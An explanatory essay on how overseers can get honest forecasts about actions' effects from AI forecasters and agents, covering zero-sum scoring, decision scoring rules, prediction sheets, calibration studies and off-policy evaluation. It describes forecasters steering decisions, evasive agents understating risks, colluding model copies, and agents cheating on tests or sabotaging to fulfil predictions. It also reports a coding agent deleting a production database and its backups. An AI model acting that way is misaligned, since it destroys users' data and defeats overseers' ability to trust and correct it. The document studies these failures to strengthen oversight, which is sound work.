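Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

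| Predicted risk | Extra care | True risk | Expected Brier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |

No forecast can be correct here, because every prediction above 70% leads to a true risk of 20%, and every other prediction leads to a true risk of 90%. Ordinary training would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that managed to minimize its error would predict exactly 70%, and 90% of these patients would die.

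The hospital can ask for two conditional forecasts instead: the risk with extra care and the risk without it. Both now have correct answers, 20% and 90%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, identify when this works. When the overseer knows only which factors can influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if taking the action into account removes every connection between the forecast and the outcome. This condition holds when the forecast influences the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. The condition could fail in the hospital if nurses gave up on a patient after seeing a forecast of 95%, whether or not the patient received extra care.

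Even when correct forecasts exist, the forecaster may have no reason to report them. Suppose a patient's risk of death is 20% with extra care and 90% without it. If the forecaster reports these risks honestly, the hospital provides extra care, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk is 95% with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital withholds the care and more patients die, but the forecaster's expected squared error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

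### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and rewards each for being more accurate than the others. Each forecaster's reward is its score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero.

With two forecasters and the Brier score, their expected errors are q(1 − q) + (p₁ − q)² and q(1 − q) + (p₂ − q)², where q is the true probability and p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts. The first forecaster's expected payment is the second's error minus its own:

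(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The term q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the action's result is, cancels out. If both forecasters are honest, each expects a payment of zero whichever action the overseer takes. Neither can gain by steering the overseer towards a more predictable action or by making the result less predictable, because a change in predictability affects both forecasters equally.

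The overseer also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, it uses the most favourable forecast for each action and then picks the action that looks best. Suppose both hospital forecasters falsely claim that the risk is 95% with extra care. The hospital withholds care and both score zero. But if one of them changes its forecast to the true 20%, the hospital provides care, and the honest forecaster scores (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.56 because the other's forecast was badly wrong.

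A forecaster could try to prevent extra care by claiming that the risk without it is only 10%. The hospital would believe this, but the forecaster would lose (0.10 − 0.90)² = 0.64 to an honest rival. Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, honest reporting by all of them is an equilibrium, so none can gain by changing its report alone. In every equilibrium, the overseer takes the best action. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only those with this zero-sum form can achieve this result, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

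#### Forecasts for the rejected actions

Forecasters still gain nothing by being accurate about actions that the overseer rejects, but a rival can exploit their large errors. Suppose the best repair works 50% of the time and a second works 40% of the time, but a forecaster claims that the second never works. A rival can predict slightly more than 50% for the second repair, so that the overseer tries it. The rival is then wrong by about ten percentage points and the first forecaster by forty, so the rival wins. In this example, the threat does not deter errors smaller than ten points.

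An overseer could remove these errors by always choosing an action on which the forecasters disagree. In theory, this makes it strictly best for forecasters to be honest about every action, but tiny accidental differences between forecasts would make the overseer's choice essentially random. Believing the most favourable forecast is safer, since small errors in the forecasts usually still lead to a nearly optimal choice.

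The overseer can also randomize among several acceptable actions, which gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about each one. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the overseer never has to give a catastrophic action any chance of being chosen. This could suit an overseer that uses forecasts to train an agent and needs accurate scores for several reasonable actions, not just the one it took.

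#### Describing the actions in enough detail

A forecaster can still influence details that the list of actions leaves out. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks about restaurants but not about dishes. The forecaster could predict that the diner will not enjoy the meal, which would lead the diner to order something cheap. Similarly, if the listed action is "delete old logs", the agent can read the forecast before choosing which logs to delete.

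Detailed descriptions produce a very long list of actions. The overseer can search it by splitting the list in half, asking which half leads to a better result, and repeating with that half. This takes about 10 comparisons for 1,000 actions and 20 for a million. Hudson proves that the forecasters still have no reason to lie during such a search.

### Results of Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker chose actions using the forecasts. The training method let the forecasting model learn how its predictions affected the decision, so the model could easily learn to steer the decision if doing so raised its score.

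Without a safeguard, the model steered the decision maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. This made it the most accurate model on the actions taken, so an overseer who checked only those forecasts would have preferred this manipulative model. Its average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results kept improving.

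In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Removing the reward for steering reduced the behaviour, but zero-sum training with two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced it faster and further. Hudson suggests that the small differences created an incentive to get the more accurate prediction's action chosen, which corrected errors that would otherwise have remained hidden.

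These experiments gave every action at least a small chance of being chosen, so they tested an easier case than the deterministic choice in Hudson's main theorem. The results changed little when Hudson excluded the worse half of the actions, but nobody has yet shown that the method works with real data.

### When forecasters know different things

Hudson's proof assumes that the forecasters have the same knowledge. If one knows less than another, the incentive to steer can return. Suppose the hospital's second forecaster has learned only from past records, in which the sickest patients received extra care, so it sincerely predicts a 50% risk of death with extra care and 45% without. The first forecaster knows that the true risks are 20% with extra care and 90% without.

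If the first forecaster is honest, the hospital provides care and the forecaster scores (0.50 − 0.20)² = 0.09. If it instead claims the risk with care is 60%, the most favourable forecasts are 50% with care and 45% without, so the hospital withholds care. The first forecaster's prediction for that choice is correct and its rival's is badly wrong, so the first forecaster scores (0.45 − 0.90)² = 0.20. Steering the decision now raises its score because the hospital makes the choice for which the rival's forecast is least accurate.

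Using two copies of the same model with the same information largely solves this problem but makes it easier for them to collude. If both copies give the same dishonest forecast, each scores zero, the same as if both were honest. Their shared forecast is unstable only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed and tries to outscore it. A copy that expects the other to match any change it makes has no incentive to switch to an honest forecast.

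Hudson's training method avoids this by holding one prediction fixed while updating the other. This gives the model an incentive to correct a shared lie during training, but it does not guarantee that a capable model will treat its copy as a rival after training. An overseer should also keep the copies from communicating, although identical models may coordinate without messages.

If both copies underestimate a risk by the same amount, their errors cancel and neither is penalized. The overseer therefore can't judge the forecasters' accuracy from zero-sum scores, so it should also record their ordinary scores, without using them as rewards.

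### Adjusting for unpredictability without a rival

Boeken and colleagues offer ways to work with a single forecaster. They prove that the usual approach, applying an ordinary scoring rule to the forecast for the chosen action, cannot guarantee honesty for every way forecasts might influence decisions. In some cases, the forecaster gains by misreporting its forecast even for the action that the overseer takes.

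One alternative is to reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is for the overseer and add a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose the overseer rates outcomes from 0 to 1 and knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than 0.1. If the bonus is between 0 and 0.1, steering towards a worse action lowers the forecaster's expected reward, because the loss from the worse outcome is larger than any gain in the bonus. This requires the overseer to rate the outcomes and to know a minimum gap between the actions' expected values.

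The other alternative is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and remove that part from the score. The overseer needs several similar cases with the same action. If it observes n cases, in which the event happens at a rate r, it charges a forecaster who predicted p

(r − p)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1)

Suppose the forecaster predicts that patients given extra care have a 20% risk of death, and 12 of the next 50 die, a rate of 24%. The charge is 0.0016 − 0.0037 = −0.0021, so the forecaster receives a small payment. Over many groups, the average charge equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. An honest forecaster therefore expects a charge of zero whether or not the hospital provides the extra care. As in Hudson's method, q(1 − q) no longer affects the payment.

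This also works with as few as two cases, because random variation cancels out on average. But it does not punish a forecaster for lying about an action that the overseer never takes. It is also of little use for a one-off decision, such as whether to delete a company's only copy of its records.

### Scoring against an earlier signal

An overseer can keep forecasters' payments from depending on its decision by asking them to predict something it will know before it acts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) calls the thing they predict a proxy. In the simplest version, the overseer has private evidence about one of the actions, and each forecaster has separate evidence of the same kind. The forecasters predict what the overseer's evidence shows and are paid for improving the prediction. The overseer then combines their forecasts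 with its own evidence and takes the best action, without a random draw.

Suppose each action is equally likely to be good or bad, and each piece of evidence is right two times out of three. A forecaster who sees favourable evidence about an action believes the action has a 2/3 chance of being good. The probability that the overseer's evidence about the same action is also favourable is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 56%. The forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting 56%, and the overseer can infer the forecaster's evidence from this report.

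In Wang and Pfeiffer's example, one forecaster has favourable evidence about action 1 and another has favourable evidence about action 2. The overseer has unfavourable evidence about action 1, so it chooses action 2. The first forecaster loses money this time even though it reported honestly. The second earns nothing because the overseer has no evidence about action 2. Both would still gain on average over many decisions.

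Wang and Pfeiffer tested this method with three simulated forecasters that learned from their payments. After about five million rounds, the overseer's decisions were as good as those of a statistical model given everyone's evidence.

If the overseer has no evidence of its own, it can get some from an adviser who receives a share of the overseer's gains. It can also ask two other people for their evidence, reward them when their answers agree, and penalize agreement that does not depend on the evidence. Whoever supplies the evidence must not collude with the forecasters.

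The method can be useful when outcomes take months to appear, because the overseer can pay forecasters immediately. But it rewards them only for information that helps predict the proxy. For the log deletion, the overseer could privately ask a lawyer whether auditors are likely to request the old files, and have forecasters predict the lawyer's answer. A forecaster who knows that the backup program needs those logs would earn nothing for saying so, because the lawyer's answer does not depend on how the backup program works.

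## Asking the AI agent to predict the effects of its own actions

The agent that proposes an action often knows more about it than anyone else. In the log example, the agent has read the backup program's source code and the separate forecaster has not, so the easiest way for the overseer to learn about the backup problem is to ask the agent. But the agent may earn a reward for freeing disk space, and an honest answer could lead the overseer to reject the action.

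Agents also act on predictions that they never state. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which is used for testing, and had not read the documentation. That may not be the real reason for the deletion. But if the agent had written "this will delete nothing outside staging" before it ran the command, someone could have checked the claim first.

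### A prediction sheet for the log deletion

The overseer can make such predictions a condition of acting:

1. The agent lists the effects it expects, including unwanted ones, with a deadline and a probability for each.
2. The overseer stores the list where the agent cannot change it, then decides whether to allow the action.
3. If the action runs, the overseer checks at each deadline whether the effect occurred.
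4. A proper scoring rule turns each probability and result into a score.

Suppose the overseer allows the deletion on one server that it can restore from a separate copy. The table compares the sheets of two agents, a candid one and one that wants to make the deletion look safe. Both have read the backup program's code.

| Predicted effect | Candid | Evasive | Result | Brier score, candid | Brier score, evasive |
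|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the disk is free within an hour | 99% | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| A service stops within a day | 2% | 1% | No | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| A backup fails within a month | 90% | 5% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.9025 |
| Someone asks for a deleted file within a month | 20% | 2% | No | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| An audit fails within a year because of the deletion | 30% | 1% | Not yet known | – | – |

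After a month, the candid agent's average is 0.013 and the evasive agent's is 0.226. But the backup had a 10% chance of surviving, and if it had, the candid agent's average would have been the higher one, at 0.213 compared with 0.001. The overseer therefore needs many sheets before it can judge an agent by its record.

The score also has to matter to the agent. An overseer could give agents with good records more freedom, or use the scores in training. *WMLLM* (2026) requires an agent to predict the consequences of its candidate solution before acting, and makes the prediction error part of the agent's training signal.

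In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler procedure without probabilities. Before each shell command, a coding agent had to choose one of seven types of action, such as collecting information or making a lasting change, and give a reason. The software that ran the commands compared the files before and after each command and kept a journal that the agent could not edit. If the agent declared a command read-only and a file changed, the software recorded a contradiction in the journal.

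The experiment used programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Two models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. The journal revealed the cheating in 44 of these, each time through the agent's own stated reason. One agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values to pass the tests. The automatic comparison found contradictions in only three runs. The method therefore worked because the agents were candid, and they had little reason to hide the cheating because the software took no action on what it found.

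### Paying an agent that also recommends the action

If the agent chooses which action to propose, Brier scores give it a reason to prefer actions with predictable effects, as they do for a disinterested forecaster. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) examines which payments avoid this problem. In its setup, an expert recommends an action and predicts the result, the overseer follows the recommendation, and the expert's payment depends on the prediction and the outcome. The payment rule is proper if recommending the best action for the overseer and honestly predicting its result maximizes the expert's expected payment.

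They prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and about that action's expected utility, meaning the average value of its result to the overseer. A bonus for accuracy about anything else, such as the chance of a failed audit, would favour actions for which this is easy to predict. Apart from edge cases, an expert can therefore misdescribe the possible results without losing any reward, as long as the reported average value is correct.

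They also prove that the payment must have the form

f(m) × y − c(m)

where m is the expected utility that the expert reports and y is the utility the overseer actually obtains. The multiplier f(m) can never be negative and can't fall as m rises, and c(m) is a charge that depends only on the report. When utilities are positive, a simple example is m × y − m²/2. Suppose that moving the logs to cheap storage has an expected utility of 0.8 and deleting them has one of 0.4.

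| Recommendation | Reported utility | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Move the logs | 0.8 (true) | 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 |
| Move the logs | 1.0 (exaggerated) | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Delete the logs | 0.4 (true) | 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08 |
| Delete the logs | 0.8 (exaggerated) | 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret this as selling the expert shares in the overseer's project. Each share pays y, and the price of the next share equals m, the number the expert already holds. The expert buys until the price reaches the payout it expects, which reveals the expected utility. Owning shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action. A negative multiplier would amount to short-selling, so the expert would profit if the project went badly. The same restriction applies when the overseer consults several experts.

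Because the payment includes y, the overseer has to measure how good the outcome was. A company can use its own market value. For the log deletion, the overseer would have to weigh free disk space against a failed backup and an audit that may come months later. If it counts only disk space and working services, the agent is rewarded for those and will recommend deletion. Even with a good measure, the overseer learns only that deletion is worth 0.4. It can't reliably tell which harm makes the value so low, so these payments cannot replace the separate rows of the prediction sheet.

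### When the agent has a stake in the decision

An agent may gain from the decision as well as from the payment for its forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) analyses this problem using the example of a company that asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product. The division head gains influence if the company develops the product, and so has a reason to exaggerate the demand.

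Boutilier proposes paying the expert a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. The benefit and the deduction cancel, so the expert's net gain is the proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form.

Suppose an overseer permits the log deletion if the agent reports a chance below 20% of an audit this year. The agent believes the chance is 30%, and permission is worth 0.5 points to it. If the overseer penalizes the agent only by its Brier score, reporting 19% instead of 30% raises the agent's expected penalty by (0.30 − 0.19)² = 0.012 points but gains it 0.5 points. If the overseer also deducts 0.5 points whenever it grants permission, the deduction cancels that gain, so the agent can only lose by misreporting.

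The deduction can make the expected payment negative, so a human expert might refuse to take part. To prevent this, the overseer may have to pay for the difference between the expert's favourite decision and the one the overseer takes. An overseer that can require an AI agent to answer avoids that cost.

Boutilier also considers an overseer that knows how much the expert values each possible result only to within a margin δ. The expert can then gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the overseer estimates every value in the same way, such as by always using the midpoint of the possible range. With such uniform estimates, the Brier score and δ = 0.01, the largest shift in its forecast that the expert could gain from is √0.01, or ten percentage points. Misreporting harms the overseer only if it changes the decision, so Boutilier suggests making the penalties steepest near the decision threshold.

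This is difficult to apply to AI agents for two reasons. First, Boutilier assumes that the overseer sees whether the predicted event happens, whatever the overseer decides. That is reasonable for an audit, but if the overseer blocks a deletion, nobody can observe whether it would have broken the backup. Second, the overseer must know the agent's stake. Developers know what reward they give for finishing a task, but training may have produced goals they don't know about, in which case they have no reliable value for δ.

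### How well agents predict their own results

Even an agent with no reason to mislead may predict badly. Most experiments test whether agents can predict success at a task, which is easier to measure than side effects. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, although most gave higher probabilities to tasks they could solve.

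Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models had a 50% chance of completing each one. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, learned to decline more contracts and earned more, yet all remained overconfident. On longer software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

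In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 100 difficult software tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, another agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
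| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. But for GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so the overseer could have done as well by reducing every estimate. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates more for bad solutions, but the differences could be due to chance.

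More reasoning may not improve an agent's predictions. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) had agents predict their own scores on long, specialized tasks and found that reasoning had almost no effect on their overconfidence.

#### Effects that agents overlook

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing predictions of effects. Eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, controlled a character in simulated homes. Each model forecast the final result before starting. After each action, it reported whether the action had made progress, changed nothing or undone something. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or reversed an earlier achievement without an error message.

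Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. During the tasks, they recognized real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice setbacks. In one case, the character dropped a piece of bread, and the model inferred from the empty hand that the character had eaten it, though the bread was visible on the floor. In another, the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed after the character dropped a mop. False reports of progress also tended to make models more confident of final success. An overseer should therefore fill in the results on a prediction sheet from its own observations instead of asking the agent what happened. The models' confidence was still useful for choosing which reports to check, since correct reports tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

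Agents can also misjudge effects that depend on other people. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had an agent plan moves in the strategy game Diplomacy by simulating them with a language model. When the simulation did not include the other players' moves, plans looked more successful than they were in the real game. For the log deletion, the agent might predict the effect on the disk well but not what an auditor or a colleague will do.

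#### Training agents to predict better

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to state its chance of success at every step of a household task in a text-based game. The reward included a Brier score based on whether the attempt succeeded. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success rates fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model did not become worse at the tasks. But it mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An agent trained this way might learn that log deletions often go wrong without noticing that a particular deletion will break the backup.

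Training can also improve predictions of specific effects. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent repairing a mail server. After being trained to simulate environments, the agent correctly predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before looking up where to send their mail, so the fix it had considered would not work. Before this training, it got the order of those two steps wrong and ran out of time.

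### Predicting what the agent will do later

The effects of an action can depend on what the agent does next. If the agent says it will copy the logs before deleting them, the overseer needs to know whether it will do so.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such self-knowledge in twelve model configurations with nine evaluations of behaviour, including lying under pressure and breaking policies while using tools. Each model predicted how often it would show a behaviour in different situations. The paper measured accuracy by correlation, where 1 means the predictions track the actual rates perfectly and 0 means they do not track them at all.

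| What the model received | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general. Asking models about themselves did not make their predictions more accurate, and given only a description, they put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower on average than a generic agent's. An overseer may therefore do better to ask what a capable AI agent would do in the same situation. The overseer can also give the agent's past record to another model, because another model predicted the agent's behaviour better than the agent did from the same record.

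Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some narrow predictions but changed the models' behaviour too, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it.

Earlier experiments suggested that models have some special knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own answers did better than other models trained to predict the same answers. Other researchers attribute this to similarity, since a model is more like itself than any other model is. The experiments also concerned answers to single prompts, which may be easier to predict than behaviour across many situations.

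#### Reading the plan instead of asking

An overseer with access to an agent's internal computations could try to predict its behaviour from them instead of asking the agent. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this by training a separate network to predict the next five moves of several agents playing Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. For MuZero, which searches through possible moves before acting, giving the network access to the agent's plan raised the share of fully correct five-move predictions from 40% to 87%. Access to internal activity helped less for agents without an explicit plan.

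The researchers also tried predicting the agents' moves by running them in a learned simulation of the game. When they made the simulation less accurate, predictions based on the agents' internal plans held up better than those based on simulated play. The results were more mixed when they predicted whether an agent would step on a certain blue tile within five moves. For the agents without an explicit plan, using internal activity did not improve this prediction, probably because the tile had no effect on their reward and they ignored it. An overseer can have the same problem when predicting side effects. If the agent's reward does not depend on the audit, its internal state may contain little about the audit.

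### Closing the gaps in a prediction sheet

An agent can write predictions that are too vague to be wrong. EPISTEME rejected reasons shorter than twenty characters, but a longer reason can still leave out what the agent is about to do. In three of the five cheating runs that EPISTEME missed, the agent changed a test after giving a reason that only described the problem, for example that the test was incorrect. A fixed vocabulary can make declarations easier to check. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each tool by whether it only computes, reads data, makes a correctable change or makes an irreversible one, and lists the resources the tool reads and writes. The overseer can require every prediction about later effects to include a deadline, a probability and a way to check the result.

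Leaving out an effect is harder to prevent. If the evasive agent omitted the row about backups, its average score after a month would improve from 0.226 to 0.0002. The overseer can require standard rows for backups, services and access to data, and treat any effect missing from the sheet as a prediction of 0%. An agent that assigns an effect probability q then expects a penalty of q if it omits the effect and q(1 − q) if it lists the effect with that probability, so listing it lowers the expected penalty by q². This reduction is 0.81 for the failed backup but only 0.0001 for a 1% chance of losing every customer record. The overseer should therefore give severe harms much more weight, and set the weights before the agent makes its predictions.

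This penalty works only if someone notices the missing effect. EPISTEME could detect every lasting change because it confined the agent to one set of files and cut off its network access. Changes made through outside services are harder to detect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a tool may send data elsewhere or schedule a later action without showing this in its interface. It recommends combining sandbox test runs with monitoring of outgoing data, and marking effects as uncertain where the evidence is incomplete.

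An agent can also improve its score by making a prediction come true. If it has predicted a 90% chance of a failed backup, its expected Brier score is 0.09, but it can lower this to 0.01 by breaking the backup itself. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) describe the same danger in a company's internal prediction market, where someone who bets against a product's release may sabotage the release. They identify the proper scoring rules that don't reward such acts, but show that these rules can make the overseer overpay. Selling the agent shares in the overseer's utility gives it a reason to protect the backup, if the utility measure includes backups. The overseer can also remove the agent's access to the backup system until the deadline has passed.

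Harms that appear after the last scoring date do not lower the agent's reward. If training uses only the one-month results, the agent can learn to prefer actions whose damage takes longer to appear. The overseer could withhold part of the reward until the year is over, but by then the developers may have replaced the agent. The overseer can instead ask the agent to predict earlier signs of the same harm, such as whether a mock audit next week will find records missing. For harms with no early sign, the overseer needs an estimate from a forecaster that did not propose the action.

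## Estimating effects from records of past actions

Records of past actions do not depend on what the agent says about itself. A company that has managed servers for years may know how thousands of earlier deletions turned out. But a new agent would choose what to delete differently from the people or programs that made those deletions, so its results could be much better or worse.

Off-policy evaluation corrects for this difference. A policy here is any way of choosing actions, including a partly random one. The method uses records made under an old policy to estimate how a new policy would perform, without running it.

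### Reweighting the records

If the new policy deletes files more often than the old one, each recorded deletion should count for more. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, applied a standard statistical technique for this, importance sampling, to sequences of actions. For a single decision, each record gets the weight

w = (new policy's probability of the recorded action) / (old policy's probability of it)

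and the estimate over n records is

(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / n

where y is the recorded outcome, here 1 for harm and 0 for no harm.

Suppose a company has records of 10,000 decisions about whether to delete a folder. The old policy deleted 1% of the folders at random, 100 in total, and 2 of those deletions caused harm. The new policy always deletes. Each recorded deletion has a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100, and every other record has a weight of 0. The estimated risk is 2 × 100 / 10,000 = 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 7%. The interval is wide because only 100 of the 10,000 records are deletions. An overseer who accepts a risk of up to 5% could not tell from these records whether the new policy meets that limit.

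In this example, the evaluator could have skipped the weights and divided 2 by 100, but the weights matter when the old policy treated different cases differently. Suppose half the folders were on test machines, where the old policy deleted 1.8% of them, and half were on customer servers, where it deleted 0.2%. That makes 90 deletions on test machines and 10 on customer servers. If both harmful deletions were on customer servers, each has a weight of 1 / 0.002 = 500, and the estimate rises to 2 × 500 / 10,000 = 10%. This estimate is better because a policy that deletes everything would delete on customer servers half the time, and 2 of the 10 deletions there did harm, although it now depends on only those ten deletions.

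The evaluator needs the probability that the old policy gave to each action. A program that chooses partly at random can record these probabilities as it runs, but the evaluator has to estimate them for a human administrator. The records must also contain whatever influenced both the old choices and their outcomes, since unrecorded influences bias the result, as they do in any conditional forecast. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

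### Why long plans defeat the method

For a plan with several steps, the evaluator multiplies the weights of the steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten steps, a record of the whole plan has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

This happens, for example, if the old policy flipped a coin between two options at each step and the new policy always takes the first. With ten steps, only about 10 of 10,000 records will match the new plan from start to finish, and the others get zero weight. With twenty steps, a matching record's weight exceeds a million, and there is only about a 1% chance that 10,000 records contain any match. In the other 99% of cases, the estimated harm is zero, whatever the true risk. Importance sampling is still correct on average, because a single harmful match would produce an estimate of about 10,500%, but that doesn't help an overseer who has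 only one set of records.

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) describe a simulated car that has to climb a hill in twenty steps. They scaled results to between 0 and 1 before weighting them. Over 100,000 records, the weighted results averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316, and in theory one could have exceeded a billion.

Precup and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the problem. One is to weight each outcome only by the steps that came before it. In the coin-flip example, harm that appears right after the third step then gets a weight of 8 instead of 1,024, though the weight for harm at the end of the plan stays at 1,024. The other is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimated risk between 0% and 100% but introduces a bias that shrinks as records accumulate. If one record has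 nearly all the weight, however, the estimate will be close to that record's outcome.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) proves a lower limit on the variance of every unbiased estimate when the evaluator assumes almost nothing about the environment. The limit contains the squares of the multiplied weights, so it can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. An evaluator can do better only by assuming more, for example that two different histories left a server in the same state, so their records can be pooled.

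### Adding a model of the outcomes

The direct method uses the records to train a model that predicts the outcome of an action in a given situation. The evaluator then averages the model's predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This avoids large weights and does not require the old policy's probabilities. But *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that the model is trained without regard to the new policy, so it may be accurate mainly for actions the new policy seldom takes. Jiang and Li add that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

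The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the records to correct it. For each record, the evaluator calculates

(prediction for the new policy's action) + w × (recorded outcome − prediction for the recorded action)

and then averages the results. In the first deletion example, let the true risk be 2%, while the model predicts 3% for every deletion. The table shows the estimates when the evaluator has the old policy's probability right, and when the evaluator believes it was 1.25% instead of 1%.

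| Method | Old probability correct (1%) | Old probability wrong (1.25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Direct method | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Doubly robust | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The correction from the records removes all of the model's error of one percentage point when the probability is correct, but only 80% of it when the wrong probability makes the weights 20% too small. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of the two errors, here 1 point × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so it is zero if either the model or the probabilities are right.

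If both the model and the weights are wrong, the doubly robust estimator can do worse than importance sampling alone. In the last column, a model that predicted 5% would give a doubly robust estimate of 2.6%, further from the truth than the importance sampling estimate of 1.6%. If the records omit some of the reasons for the old choices, this can also bias both the model and the weights, and then neither corrects the other.

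The second advantage is lower variance, because the weights multiply only the model's errors, not the whole outcome. Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public datasets, hiding most of the correct answers to imitate records of past choices. The researchers knew the probabilities, so importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had smaller errors. Jiang and Li extended the estimator to plans by applying the correction at every step, working backwards from the last. In a version of the hill-climbing task with up to 100 steps, their estimator was more accurate than both forms of importance sampling they tried.

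The evaluator has to judge the new policy on records that the developers didn't use to tune it, or the policy will look better than it is. The outcome model also needs separate data, which the evaluator can get by splitting the records in two, training a model on each half and using each model to evaluate the policy on the other half.

### High-confidence lower bounds

An overseer deciding whether to allow a new policy needs to know how bad it could plausibly be. Thomas and colleagues calculate a level of performance that the new policy exceeds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

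The method replaces any weighted result above a fixed cap with the cap itself. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the original average. The evaluator chooses the cap using one twentieth of the records, then caps the results from the rest and applies a standard inequality to their mean and spread to calculate the bound.

In the hill-climbing example, where the average was 0.191, this gave a lower bound of 0.154. A common older inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, which is useless because the quantity cannot be negative.

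Even the better bound needs a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues also simulated the advertisements on a large company's website, with twenty choices per visitor. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. They needed records of 2 million visitors to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better at all. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but few companies will ever make 2 million decisions of a rarer kind, such as whether to delete server files.

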